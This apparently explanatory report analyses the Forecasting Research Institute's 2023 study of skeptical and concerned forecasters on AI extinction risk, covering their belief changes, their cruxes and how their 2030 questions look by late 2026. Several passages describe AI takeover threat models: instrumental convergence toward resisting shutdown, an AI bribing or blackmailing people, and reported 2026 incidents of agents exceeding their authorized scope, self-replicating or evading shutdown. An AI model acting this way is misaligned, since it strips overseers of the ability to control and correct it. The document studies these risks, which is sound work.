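Another participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% because the base rate at which other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared was lower than he or she had thought. The last went from 4% to 2.4% without giving a reason.

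Only the change about extinct human species looks like ordinary persuasion, where a fact or argument makes the catastrophe itself seem less likely. But the three who cited politics had moved towards the skeptics' argument throughout the study that people would react to a growing danger. Blake, a skeptic, wrote at the end of the study that humans have a much stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the concerned group seemed to think. Weeks of hearing this may have made the concerned participants more likely to find the news reassuring. FRI had no comparison group of worried people who followed the same events without taking part, so there is no way to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

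The political reasons also conflict with what the concerned group had said about itself. When FRI asked how they would react if particular AI policies came into force, members of the group often expected to change their forecasts very little. Yet some of them changed their forecasts a good deal when governments had only begun to show interest. In Kahneman's experience, people promise to change their minds and then don't. These forecasters did the opposite, which is another reason not to rely too much on what people say would change their minds.

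### Why the skeptics moved in both directions

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected the typing error, and one stayed at 0.5%. More skeptics than concerned participants mentioned learning something from other people during the study, but the resulting changes were tiny in percentage points.

The largest rise was a skeptic's, from 0.4% to 1.1%. This skeptic had become concerned about a transition period in which AI systems exert more and more control over humans before they are clearly superior, and compared it to the Thucydides trap, the idea that war is likely when a rising power threatens an established one. The skeptic also gave more weight to the possibility of an AI with no connection to human beings.

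A second skeptic doubled their forecast from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after getting a better sense of how dangerous some AI developers thought the technology was. The forecast had been 0.3% for a while, but the skeptic lowered it after working out that world output below $1 trillion would probably mean the death of at least 85% of humanity, which made the economic part of FRI's definition much harder to meet than it looked. Two others raised their forecasts slightly because 77 years is a long time, or because AI might prove so useful that people would put it in charge of dangerous things.

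On a call, the skeptic whose forecast rose a hundredfold had asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change the forecast. The answer was about 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects their forecast to rise should raise it now, because today's forecast should be the average of the forecasts they might hold later. So the skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, which was the first part of the hundredfold increase.

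Participants whose forecasts ended lower had less to say about the other side's case. One, whose forecast fell from 3% to 2%, at first became more worried after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. After the study formally ended, this participant came to expect AI progress to stagnate as companies stopped publishing their work and regulation tightened, and revised the forecast down again.

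Another skeptic went from 1.5% to 1% to match a calculation made for a different question. A third multiplied the probabilities of a chain of conditions for catastrophe and got about a hundredth of their existing forecast of 0.2%, which they admitted to having kept high as a hedge. They then halved the forecast. The fourth cut a forecast of 0.1% without explanation, then doubled the new figure to 0.02% because most other participants were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

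Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, 11 towards the other side and 4 away from it. That is a larger share than the roughly 34% of answers that Isch and colleagues counted as a change of belief. The difference may exist only because forecast records include small changes that people wouldn't mention afterwards or wouldn't count as changing their minds.

### Did the sides understand each other?

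The stalemate might have arisen because each side was rejecting a caricature of the other's view. To test this, FRI asked all participants after the study for the three best arguments on each side and grouped the answers. The table compares each side's own arguments with its opponents' account of them.

| Case | In its holders' words | In their opponents' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction needs several things, many unprecedented, to go wrong |
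| Lower risk | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Lower risk | Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The arguments for risk are mostly theoretical |
| Lower risk | People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Lower risk | There is too little evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people | (none) |
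| Lower risk | 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous | (none) |
| Higher risk | Survival needs many things to go right | (none) |
| Higher risk | Base rates are a poor guide to a transformative technology | Base rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
| Higher risk | Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has often been faster than predicted |
| Higher risk | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
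| Higher risk | Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Higher risk | Short-term incentives make AI companies careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |

The match is good, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each side understood the other's views well. Some skeptics could write in the other side's voice. Blake's version of the case for worry, for example, began with a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

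The two skeptical arguments missing from the concerned group's summary are about whether AI systems would want to harm people and how soon they could. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly about the timing of very advanced AI and the goals it would have, so the summary probably left out the points that mattered most. This may only be because FRI asked for the three best arguments, and the concerned group didn't think these were among them. Some of its members had heard both points. Yael's summary included the argument that an AI system would have no reason to kill everybody, and Quentin said that the most helpful skeptical point was how long firms would take to integrate AI into the economy.

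The skeptics also overlooked how little the concerned group needed the argument from precaution. They were much more likely than the concerned group to call precaution a strong argument for worry, on the grounds that a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That gives someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a reason to take it seriously, but the median concerned participant put it at about one in six or slightly higher.

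FRI also asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants said the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues accept that someone may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it, and that deeper understanding might take longer. They never asked participants directly whether the other group understood their arguments, and they judged for themselves how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would have had each side judge the other's summary of its arguments, much as Clark recommends. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding moderate in the body of their report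 and strong in the conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate.

### What the study can't show

Twenty-two people are too few to say much about either camp in general, and FRI chose them because they disagreed. It also chose them for being cooperative and good at explaining themselves, so they were probably easier to talk to than most people who hold these views. If even they barely moved after dozens of hours of paid discussion, a lack of polite conversation is probably not what keeps the wider dispute going.

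The unequal hours are a more serious problem. The median skeptic spent two and a half times as many hours on the dispute as the median concerned participant, and also had a reading list and sessions with experts. So the study tests reasonably well whether superforecasters become alarmed when they study the case for alarm (they didn't), but it is a weaker test of whether worried specialists calm down when they study the case against it. The concerned group moved further in percentage points despite putting in fewer hours, but mostly because of the news.

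The two groups differed in habits as well as opinions. The skeptics tended to spend longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines and answer email. FRI wondered if the skeptics were more conscientious, and some early reviewers suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, but nobody tested either idea.

Rosenberg and colleagues say that there is no evidence of anyone forecasting technology well over such long periods, and that most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Participants in both groups recognized the difficulty. Stella, from the concerned group, called their own figure a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus, a skeptic, thought that long-term forecasts were very unreliable. Some of the movement from 25% to 20% could simply be the difference between two rough guesses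 that the same person made two months apart.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the 2024 report in *Risk Analysis*, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. The 2024 report's main title had referred to the roots of the participants' disagreement rather than their changes of belief, and its subtitle was "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". For future studies, FRI has suggested a smaller group of people who work particularly well together, with research staff to support them, more time, and meetings in person.

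## What the 2023 groups agreed on about the long run, and why they still differed

At the end of the 2023 study, the two groups' median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were still 0.12% and 20%. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about a wider range of outcomes over longer periods, some extending to the year 3023, and the groups' answers were much closer.

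The groups disagreed about catastrophe, but they nearly agreed that AI will become very capable. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by more than 60% of a panel of American economists. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

### Six severe outcomes over a thousand years

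The survey included a set of severe outcomes, which FRI worded so that no two could both apply:

- AI intentionally causes human extinction.
- AI causes extinction unintentionally.
- Humans use AI to cause extinction.
- The human population falls by half because of misaligned or misused AI.
- Average well-being, as people rate their own lives, falls below 4 out of 10 because of misuse of AI.
- Average well-being falls that low because of misaligned AI or accidents.

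The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these would happen in a given period.

| Period | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and report that the groups assigned probabilities of 30% and 40% to a severe outcome within a thousand years. They call this substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer horizons and when more kinds of harm are counted.

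The gap does shrink a great deal when measured in odds. The concerned median's odds were 208 times the skeptical median's for existential catastrophe by 2100, 47 times for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years (32% against 1%), 6.5 times for any of the six outcomes before 2100, and 1.6 times for any of them over the whole thousand years. Adding milder harms therefore narrowed the gap more than adding nine centuries did.

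The final ratio is less reliable than it looks. The skeptics' first three rows add up to 39.6%, more than the reported 30%, because each row's median can come from a different person. By these sums, the groups are less than one percentage point apart. But at least three quarters of the concerned group gave "none of them" a lower probability than the median skeptic's 70%, so most of them still thought at least one of the outcomes was more likely than the typical skeptic did.

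### Is the agreement real?

The groups had different disasters in mind. Here are their medians for some of the individual outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Misuse of AI causes very low well-being | 4% | 2% |
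| Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |

The skeptics' three extinction figures add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all six outcomes this century. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, more than two fifths of their 35%. Medians don't strictly add, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. The skeptics also gave twice the probability that the concerned group did to people using AI to make life miserable. That outcome accounts for about half of the skeptics' total, and it is a fear about people rather than AI systems with goals of their own.

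The groups differed just as much on timing. The concerned group put about nine tenths of its probability before 2100, and the skeptics put about a fifth of theirs there. Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics spread their probability more evenly, which is true compared with the concerned group, but the skeptics' figures still imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% until 2200 and about a quarter of that afterwards. Over a thousand years, a risk of just 0.036% a year is enough to reach a total of 30%. Two people could therefore agree on the total but expect the danger in entirely different periods.

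So the similar totals are weak evidence of agreement about what AI will do. They are better evidence that the skeptics took the danger seriously, since 7.6% is about a one in thirteen chance of something terrible happening this century. Gus, a skeptic, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both were far too high. Timing still matters for what to do, though, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 could reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know more about it. The concerned group would regard waiting as fatal.

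### The year 2045 or the year 2450

FRI also asked by what year, if ever, participants expected AI to have displaced humans as the primary force determining the future. To count, AI had to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

This is puzzling, since the skeptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. FRI went through their written reasons and called three of them again to find out why they expected a gap of centuries. Some thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. They thought an AI system would need physical abilities to gain control of resources.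 Some expected AI to run out of useful training data. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI systems could learn from sensory data as people do.

Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet, or to become an agent that people or other AI systems kept under control. Others thought that humans and AI might gradually merge, or that AI would cause a collapse, but that humanity would recover.

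A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary complained that the displacement question mixes up very different futures. It was unclear, for example, whether the question covered people deferring to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, or slowly enhancing themselves until they were artificial intelligences. The institute's researchers conceded that their wording was "highly imperfect" and could include good outcomes. They had added the question because some participants and early readers saw an AI takeover as the main danger, but they had struggled to define a takeover. The reader suggested asking instead when the gap in ability between AI and people would match the gap between people and field mice. The researchers thought this useful, but said it would measure capability rather than who was in charge.

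The objection probably weakens the skeptics' date more than the concerned group's. A skeptic who expected humans and AI to merge could have answered with almost any year, or "never". Three of the skeptics' eleven answers were "never", so their median is the third-latest date that any of them gave, and it might have moved by centuries if a few of them had read the question differently.

The difference in timing also appears in forecasts of economic growth, which is far easier to define. FRI asked for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptical group's was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group (15%) was above the highest in the skeptical group (11.2%).

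Agreement about growth would not have settled the argument about risk either. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Stella, from the concerned group, reasoned that a world growing this fast would have found a way to control its AI systems. Hank, a skeptic, thought everyone might then be relying on the same AI-made technology, which could make the world more vulnerable to disruption.

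### Four sources of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues list four things the groups disagreed about, based on participants' forecasts and comments: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They didn't calculate how much each contributes to the gap between the groups, though their numbers allow a rough estimate for one.

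Most of the skeptics' reasons were about why the danger would take a long time to arrive. Gus thought that going from pattern matching to sentience, which he also called independent agency, would take new conceptual breakthroughs. Ash doubted that AI could cause extinction without a great advance in robotics, partly because of experience with how hard it is to keep machines running. Blake thought AI could probably build a technology capable of causing extinction at some point, but probably not in the next 77 years. The concerned group replied that clever combinations of existing methods might be enough, and that AI systems able to do research would quickly speed up the development of their successors. Quentin thought robots were unnecessary, because an AI system could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it and do much of the rest through computers.

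Skeptics accepted that an AI system might have dangerous goals but saw no reason to think such goals especially likely. Gus put the chance that a highly intelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some fellow skeptics would find this high. He thought it might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to kill every cockroach on Earth. Ash and Dean argued that an AI system would often have easier ways to achieve its goals than violence or deception.

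The concerned group answered that an AI system needn't want anyone dead. People could be a threat to its control of resources, or die as a side effect of its using up the Earth. Stella added that limiting a system's goals would not solve the problem. Even a limited goal can give a system reason to gather resources and resist interference, and sooner or later someone would build a system with an unlimited goal. Systems that were safe only because they could do little couldn't stop one with an unlimited goal.

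One anonymous skeptic agreed with much of this. The skeptic wrote that a vastly superhuman AI would take power "of course", and that in most cases it would be upsetting if it didn't. But the skeptic thought such an AI would probably share human values, because it would be trained on human data and descended from earlier AI systems. The crux is therefore whether training on human data passes on human values. Stella doubted that it does, since a system could imitate human behaviour in familiar situations without the internal processes that produce it, and then act quite differently in new ones.

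**The difficulty of killing everyone.** The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a period of a few years, and a 0.12% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave 32% and 20%. If we assume that almost any existential catastrophe would begin with such mass death, the skeptic thought that about one mass killing in eight would lead to existential catastrophe, and the concerned participant thought that about five in eight would. This difference accounts for a factor of only about five in the 167-fold gap between their forecasts of existential catastrophe. The remaining factor of 32 comes from disagreement about whether AI would kill most people. The assumption is not quite right, since a collapse could be slower, but the estimate suggests that whether remote islanders would survive is a minor part of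 the disagreement.

Riley, from the concerned group, argued that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would very probably not care about sparing the rest, leaving few survivors.

**Society's response.** Several skeptics expected people to notice AI systems behaving badly and shut them down. The skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 without wide deployment, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason. The concerned group put it at 4%. Zoe argued that the more valuable people expect AI to be, the harder it gets for countries to cooperate on safety, because each wants the advantage for itself. Teshi pointed to straightforward safety measures that the leading laboratories could already have taken but hadn't. This is the only source of disagreement on which events during the study changed several people's forecasts. Three concerned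 participants lowered theirs after seeing governments and the public react to GPT-4.

### Slow change or the fate of other species

Rosenberg and colleagues thought a more general disagreement lay beneath these four. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics started from the facts that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they thought the sudden end of humanity was the claim that needed proving. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, so they found it strange to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

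Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose, using invented numbers, that four independent things matter, such as whether alignment works and whether governments act in time, and that each has a 30% chance of going badly. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If survival requires all four to go well, its probability is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which makes extinction 76% likely. Two people who agree on the probability of each failure can therefore differ almost a hundredfold on the probability of extinction, because they disagree about whether one failure is enough to cause it.

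This fits the study better than the other worldview difference Rosenberg and colleagues report, that the concerned group was readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics did distrust such arguments. Blake said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. But when skeptics multiplied the probabilities of a chain of conditions to get a low number, they were relying on a many-step argument too. Wesley, from the concerned group, denied that the case for worry was complicated, arguing that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

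Both sides relied on history. Participants brought up the fate of the large mammals, the Industrial Revolution and the year-2000 computer bug, which caused far less trouble than many had feared. They differed over which precedent AI resembles, and careful forecasting alone cannot settle that.

Readers of FRI's online summary raised related doubts. One argued that trusting long arguments is a "worldview" only if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another thought the habit came with the position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. A third agreed but didn't think this justified the habit, arguing that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong whatever the reason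 for making them.

FRI has no evidence to show which of these readers is right. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether the difference shows up in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others. Until someone runs these tests, "worldview" is mostly a name for the disagreement that remains after people have considered the arguments about AI.

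### Disasters that the definitions leave out

The reader who disliked the displacement question also thought that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they feared. An AI system could seize control of the world, perhaps killing hundreds of millions of people, and then run a booming economy while leaving the survivors a billionth of its resources. World output and population would stay above FRI's thresholds, so this wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe.

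FRI's researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which covers any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They couldn't find criteria for judging whether that had happened, and the concerned specialists who advised them thought that extinction and collapse covered enough. The specialists may have been right for this sample, since the concerned median was already 20%. However, the objection also applies to the thousand-year survey. A takeover that left people numerous and reasonably content would fit none of the six outcomes, although some of the concerned group would regard it as a permanent defeat. The 40% therefore probably understates how likely the concerned group thought a bad future was, and the agreement with the skeptics' 30% would be weaker if the list had included such a takeover.

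### Whether one probability is enough

A deeper objection is that these questions shouldn't be answered with single probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Lohn imagines a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have firm evidence of only one star, so what Lohn calls your Belief is one in six. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. The three numbers would be the same for a normal die, but they differ here because you don't know what is on the other sides.

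He applies this to the 2023 study, using the groups' starting medians of 0.1% and 25%. Each forecaster divides a total of 1 between the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. On that basis the two groups could have had identical evidence for catastrophe:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
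|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this example, they would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown. Lohn thinks policymakers should therefore also ask experts to rate separately how strong the evidence is for a disaster and how strong it is against one.

The example is possible but unlikely to describe the people in the study. Lohn notes that their stated reasons point to different levels of Belief, because the concerned group saw positive evidence in the fate of less intelligent species. The example also depends on leaving ignorance out of the calculation. If you instead split it evenly between the two outcomes, another common convention, the same rows give about 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned group, and most of the 250-fold difference disappears.

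Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to elicit than probabilities, that analysts have had less practice with them, and that different rules for combining experts' answers can give strange and conflicting results. But his two questions are quick to ask, and the answers might have distinguished skeptics who saw strong evidence of safety from those who saw no evidence of danger. These two groups should react differently to the same news. According to Lohn, FRI's researchers have since written that such alternatives deserve more weight.

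Karger gives the best defence of stating a probability anyway in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. Even a number that is probably wrong lets others see where they disagree. The 2023 participants often called their forecasts speculative, but those forecasts revealed that the skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 and put the chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years at nearly a third.

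## The 2023 questions compared with events up to late 2026

In the 2023 study, FRI also looked for cruxes by asking participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if those events happened or didn't. Most of these questions stay open until the deadline, when FRI and its panels of judges will have to settle them. By late 2026, about half of that time had passed. The table lists ten of them in shortened form, with each group's median probability of a yes and how the answer looked by late 2026.

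| Question | Concerned | Skeptical | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Looks met |
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Near |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Undecidable |
| Developers try to disable a system costing $10 million or more after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Undecidable |
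| US rules require testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Far |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | Far |
| Intergovernmental safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | Far |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | Far |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Undecidable |
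| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Undecidable |

METR, known as ARC Evals in 2023, tests whether AI systems have abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Participants spent about an hour on the METR question and about ten minutes on each of the others, so most of these medians are based on quick guesses.

### The mathematics question

The list consisted of the Collatz conjecture (a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve or triple whole numbers), the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. A problem counted only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that prompting an AI system had produced "the key pieces of a solution".

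On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved a Millennium problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the proof showed a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones.

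A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out and is on both Hilbert's and Clay's lists. Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the file, and nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.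 But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof, though perhaps they had certified only that the code passes Lean's check. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was right.

Either result would satisfy FRI's question, so it looks met more than three years early. OpenAI's models also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, but this probably wouldn't count because it is only half of the Millennium problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guesses that the other half is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

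The skeptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so low expectations of AI in mathematics do not explain their low estimates of the danger. The outcome also matters very little to the argument about risk. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 20% if an AI system solved one of these problems by 2030 and 23.75% if none did. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. The concerned group's forecast may have been lower if a problem was solved because some participants thought an AI system this good at proofs would help with alignment research, but it may also be that different people were at the median each time.

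### Ten thousand lines without a bug

FRI took the coding question from Metaculus, a forecasting website. To count, an AI system must "reliably" write bug-free programs longer than 10,000 lines before 2030. The Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof has around a million lines, and Lean's checker is far stricter than the tests most software goes through.

The "reliably" requirement is harder to meet. A model may produce thousands of flawed arguments before one passes the checker, so one success is weak evidence of how often the model is right. Ordinary software usually has no equivalent of Lean to filter out the failures. Hansen's finding raises a further problem, because code can be free of logical errors and still not do what its description says, which most programmers would call a bug. The question's condition looks close to being met, but the answer could depend on how one defines a bug.

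### Agents that exceed their authority

During 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorized scope, and the companies paused some of their work afterwards. Two of FRI's questions concern events like these, but the incidents don't clearly resolve either one.

FRI expected the METR question to do more than any other crux to bring the two groups together. The answer is yes only if METR, or a project with similar aims, concludes that leading AI models can devise workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". An incident might show one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent might escape a test environment without anyone having tried and failed to shut it down.

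The third ability, evading shutdown, is also vague. It could mean keeping spare copies that start up when one stops, or it could require breaking into secure computing clusters and running there, which is far harder for a large model that needs specialized hardware. If evaluators disagree, a panel will try to work out what most of them believe. James, a skeptic, foresaw the problem with a yes that doesn't specify how strong the abilities are. He thought all three might appear in a "very weak" form, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

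FRI asked participants nearly the same question twice. The concerned group's median was 40% on the quick version and 25% on the longer one, while the skeptics' was 1% both times. The longer version allowed for evaluators other than METR, which made it easier to satisfy in that respect, so the concerned group's lower figure probably comes from an extra 50 minutes of thought.

The second question is about developers who try "to disable or destroy" one of their own systems after it has sought power. Many behaviors qualify, including hacking, taking large amounts of computing power, trying to manipulate people, and getting around the developer's attempts to restrict the system. One instance is enough, so the power-seeking half of the question is easy to meet.

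The other half of the question is unclear, because disabling a system could mean different things when one model can run as thousands of agents. A company might stop the agents that misbehaved and keep the model, or halt a training run and restart it a few weeks later with better safeguards. Both are attempts to disable something, but neither destroys the model that cost $10 million to develop, and FRI didn't name anyone to decide whether they count. If stopping the agents is enough, the question has probably been met or nearly met. If the developer has to retire the model, it may be far from met.

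### Rules, treaties and money

The two groups disagreed more about mandatory testing in the United States than about any other question in the study. The concerned group put the probability at 80% and the other group put it at 10%. As of October 2026 the country had no general federal testing requirement. More than three years remained, and a narrow rule might be enough, because FRI didn't specify which AI systems it would have to cover. But neither group's median forecast of catastrophe would change with the outcome, so the concerned group expected governments to act and apparently also thought a testing rule wouldn't help much.

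The question about a six-month pause requires "enforced international agreements" to stop research that makes AI more capable, so a company pausing its own work doesn't count. In October 2026 there was no sign of such an agreement, and OpenAI was still announcing results from models it had not released. Those results don't by themselves rule out an agreement, since a company could keep using a model after it had stopped developing new ones.

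The safety body is a similar case. It must be an organization with a budget of at least $20 million that verifies whether its members keep to a set of standards, so talks between Washington and Beijing would not count, however serious. A panel drawn from the leadership of alignment organizations must also agree that the people running it understand existential risk. Meeting all these conditions by 2030 would be difficult.

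Investment would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level only if the whole industry collapsed, and companies able to put 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem do not look short of money. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 9% with a pause and 10% with a collapse, compared with above 20% without them. The pause and the collapse are among the events that would have reassured this group most, but they are also among the least likely on the list.

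### Have the forecasters and researchers changed their minds?

Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, if FRI surveys them again in 2030, will give a median estimate of at least 5% for the chance of extinction by AI this century. Their median in 2022 was 0.38%, so it would have to rise about thirteenfold.

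There seems to be no comparable new forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2025 accuracy check gave no new estimate of extinction risk. FRI also announced a panel that would survey experts repeatedly, but about AI progress.

The AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad gave superforecasters a reason to reconsider their forecasts. But a surprise about capability may not raise their estimates of risk much, since their median forecast for extinction rose only to 1% even when they assumed AGI. A median of 5% in 2030 therefore looks unlikely unless something persuades them that AI is dangerous as well as capable. The skeptics in the 2023 study said they would update on either outcome, and their median forecast of existential catastrophe was 1% if the superforecasters reached 5% and 0.02% if they didn't.

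The concerned group's equivalent question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their probability of existential catastrophe had halved. No published source seems to give before-and-after figures for all five, and FRI's question doesn't include their starting estimates.

Under FRI's wording, a researcher who becomes less worried but never publishes a new estimate also counts toward a no, the same as one who is as worried as before. The concerned group's median forecast was 6% if three of the researchers halved their estimates and about 32% if they didn't. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that the group would become more alarmed in 2030 merely because three researchers hadn't published new estimates. The group would presumably look at what the researchers had said, but then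 the formal answer to the question would no longer be what changed their minds.

### Which group is ahead

If things stayed as they looked in late 2026, the mathematics question would resolve yes and the four questions on testing, the pause, the safety body and investment would resolve no. Each group's rough score is then the sum of the Brier penalties on its medians, calculated with and without a yes on the two questions about dangerous behavior. Lower totals are better.

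| METR finding and disabled system | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Both yes | 2.58 | 2.56 |

The skeptics are well ahead if both answers are no, mostly because the concerned group was so confident about mandatory testing, but the groups are nearly tied if both are yes. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the two questions that are hardest to decide, and a panel's interpretation of "disable" could affect the result more than the forecasters' knowledge of AI.

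Seven questions is a small sample, and a different selection would change the totals. Rosenberg and colleagues also left open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100. In the 2022 tournament, researchers found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, which suggests it should not increase trust by much.

### Reading the same event in two ways

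Rosenberg and colleagues warned that participants' expectations would affect what they imagined when they answered a question. If FRI asked whether an AI system would resist being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture something harmless that only technically met the criteria. They would then give very different forecasts of what a yes would mean, even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

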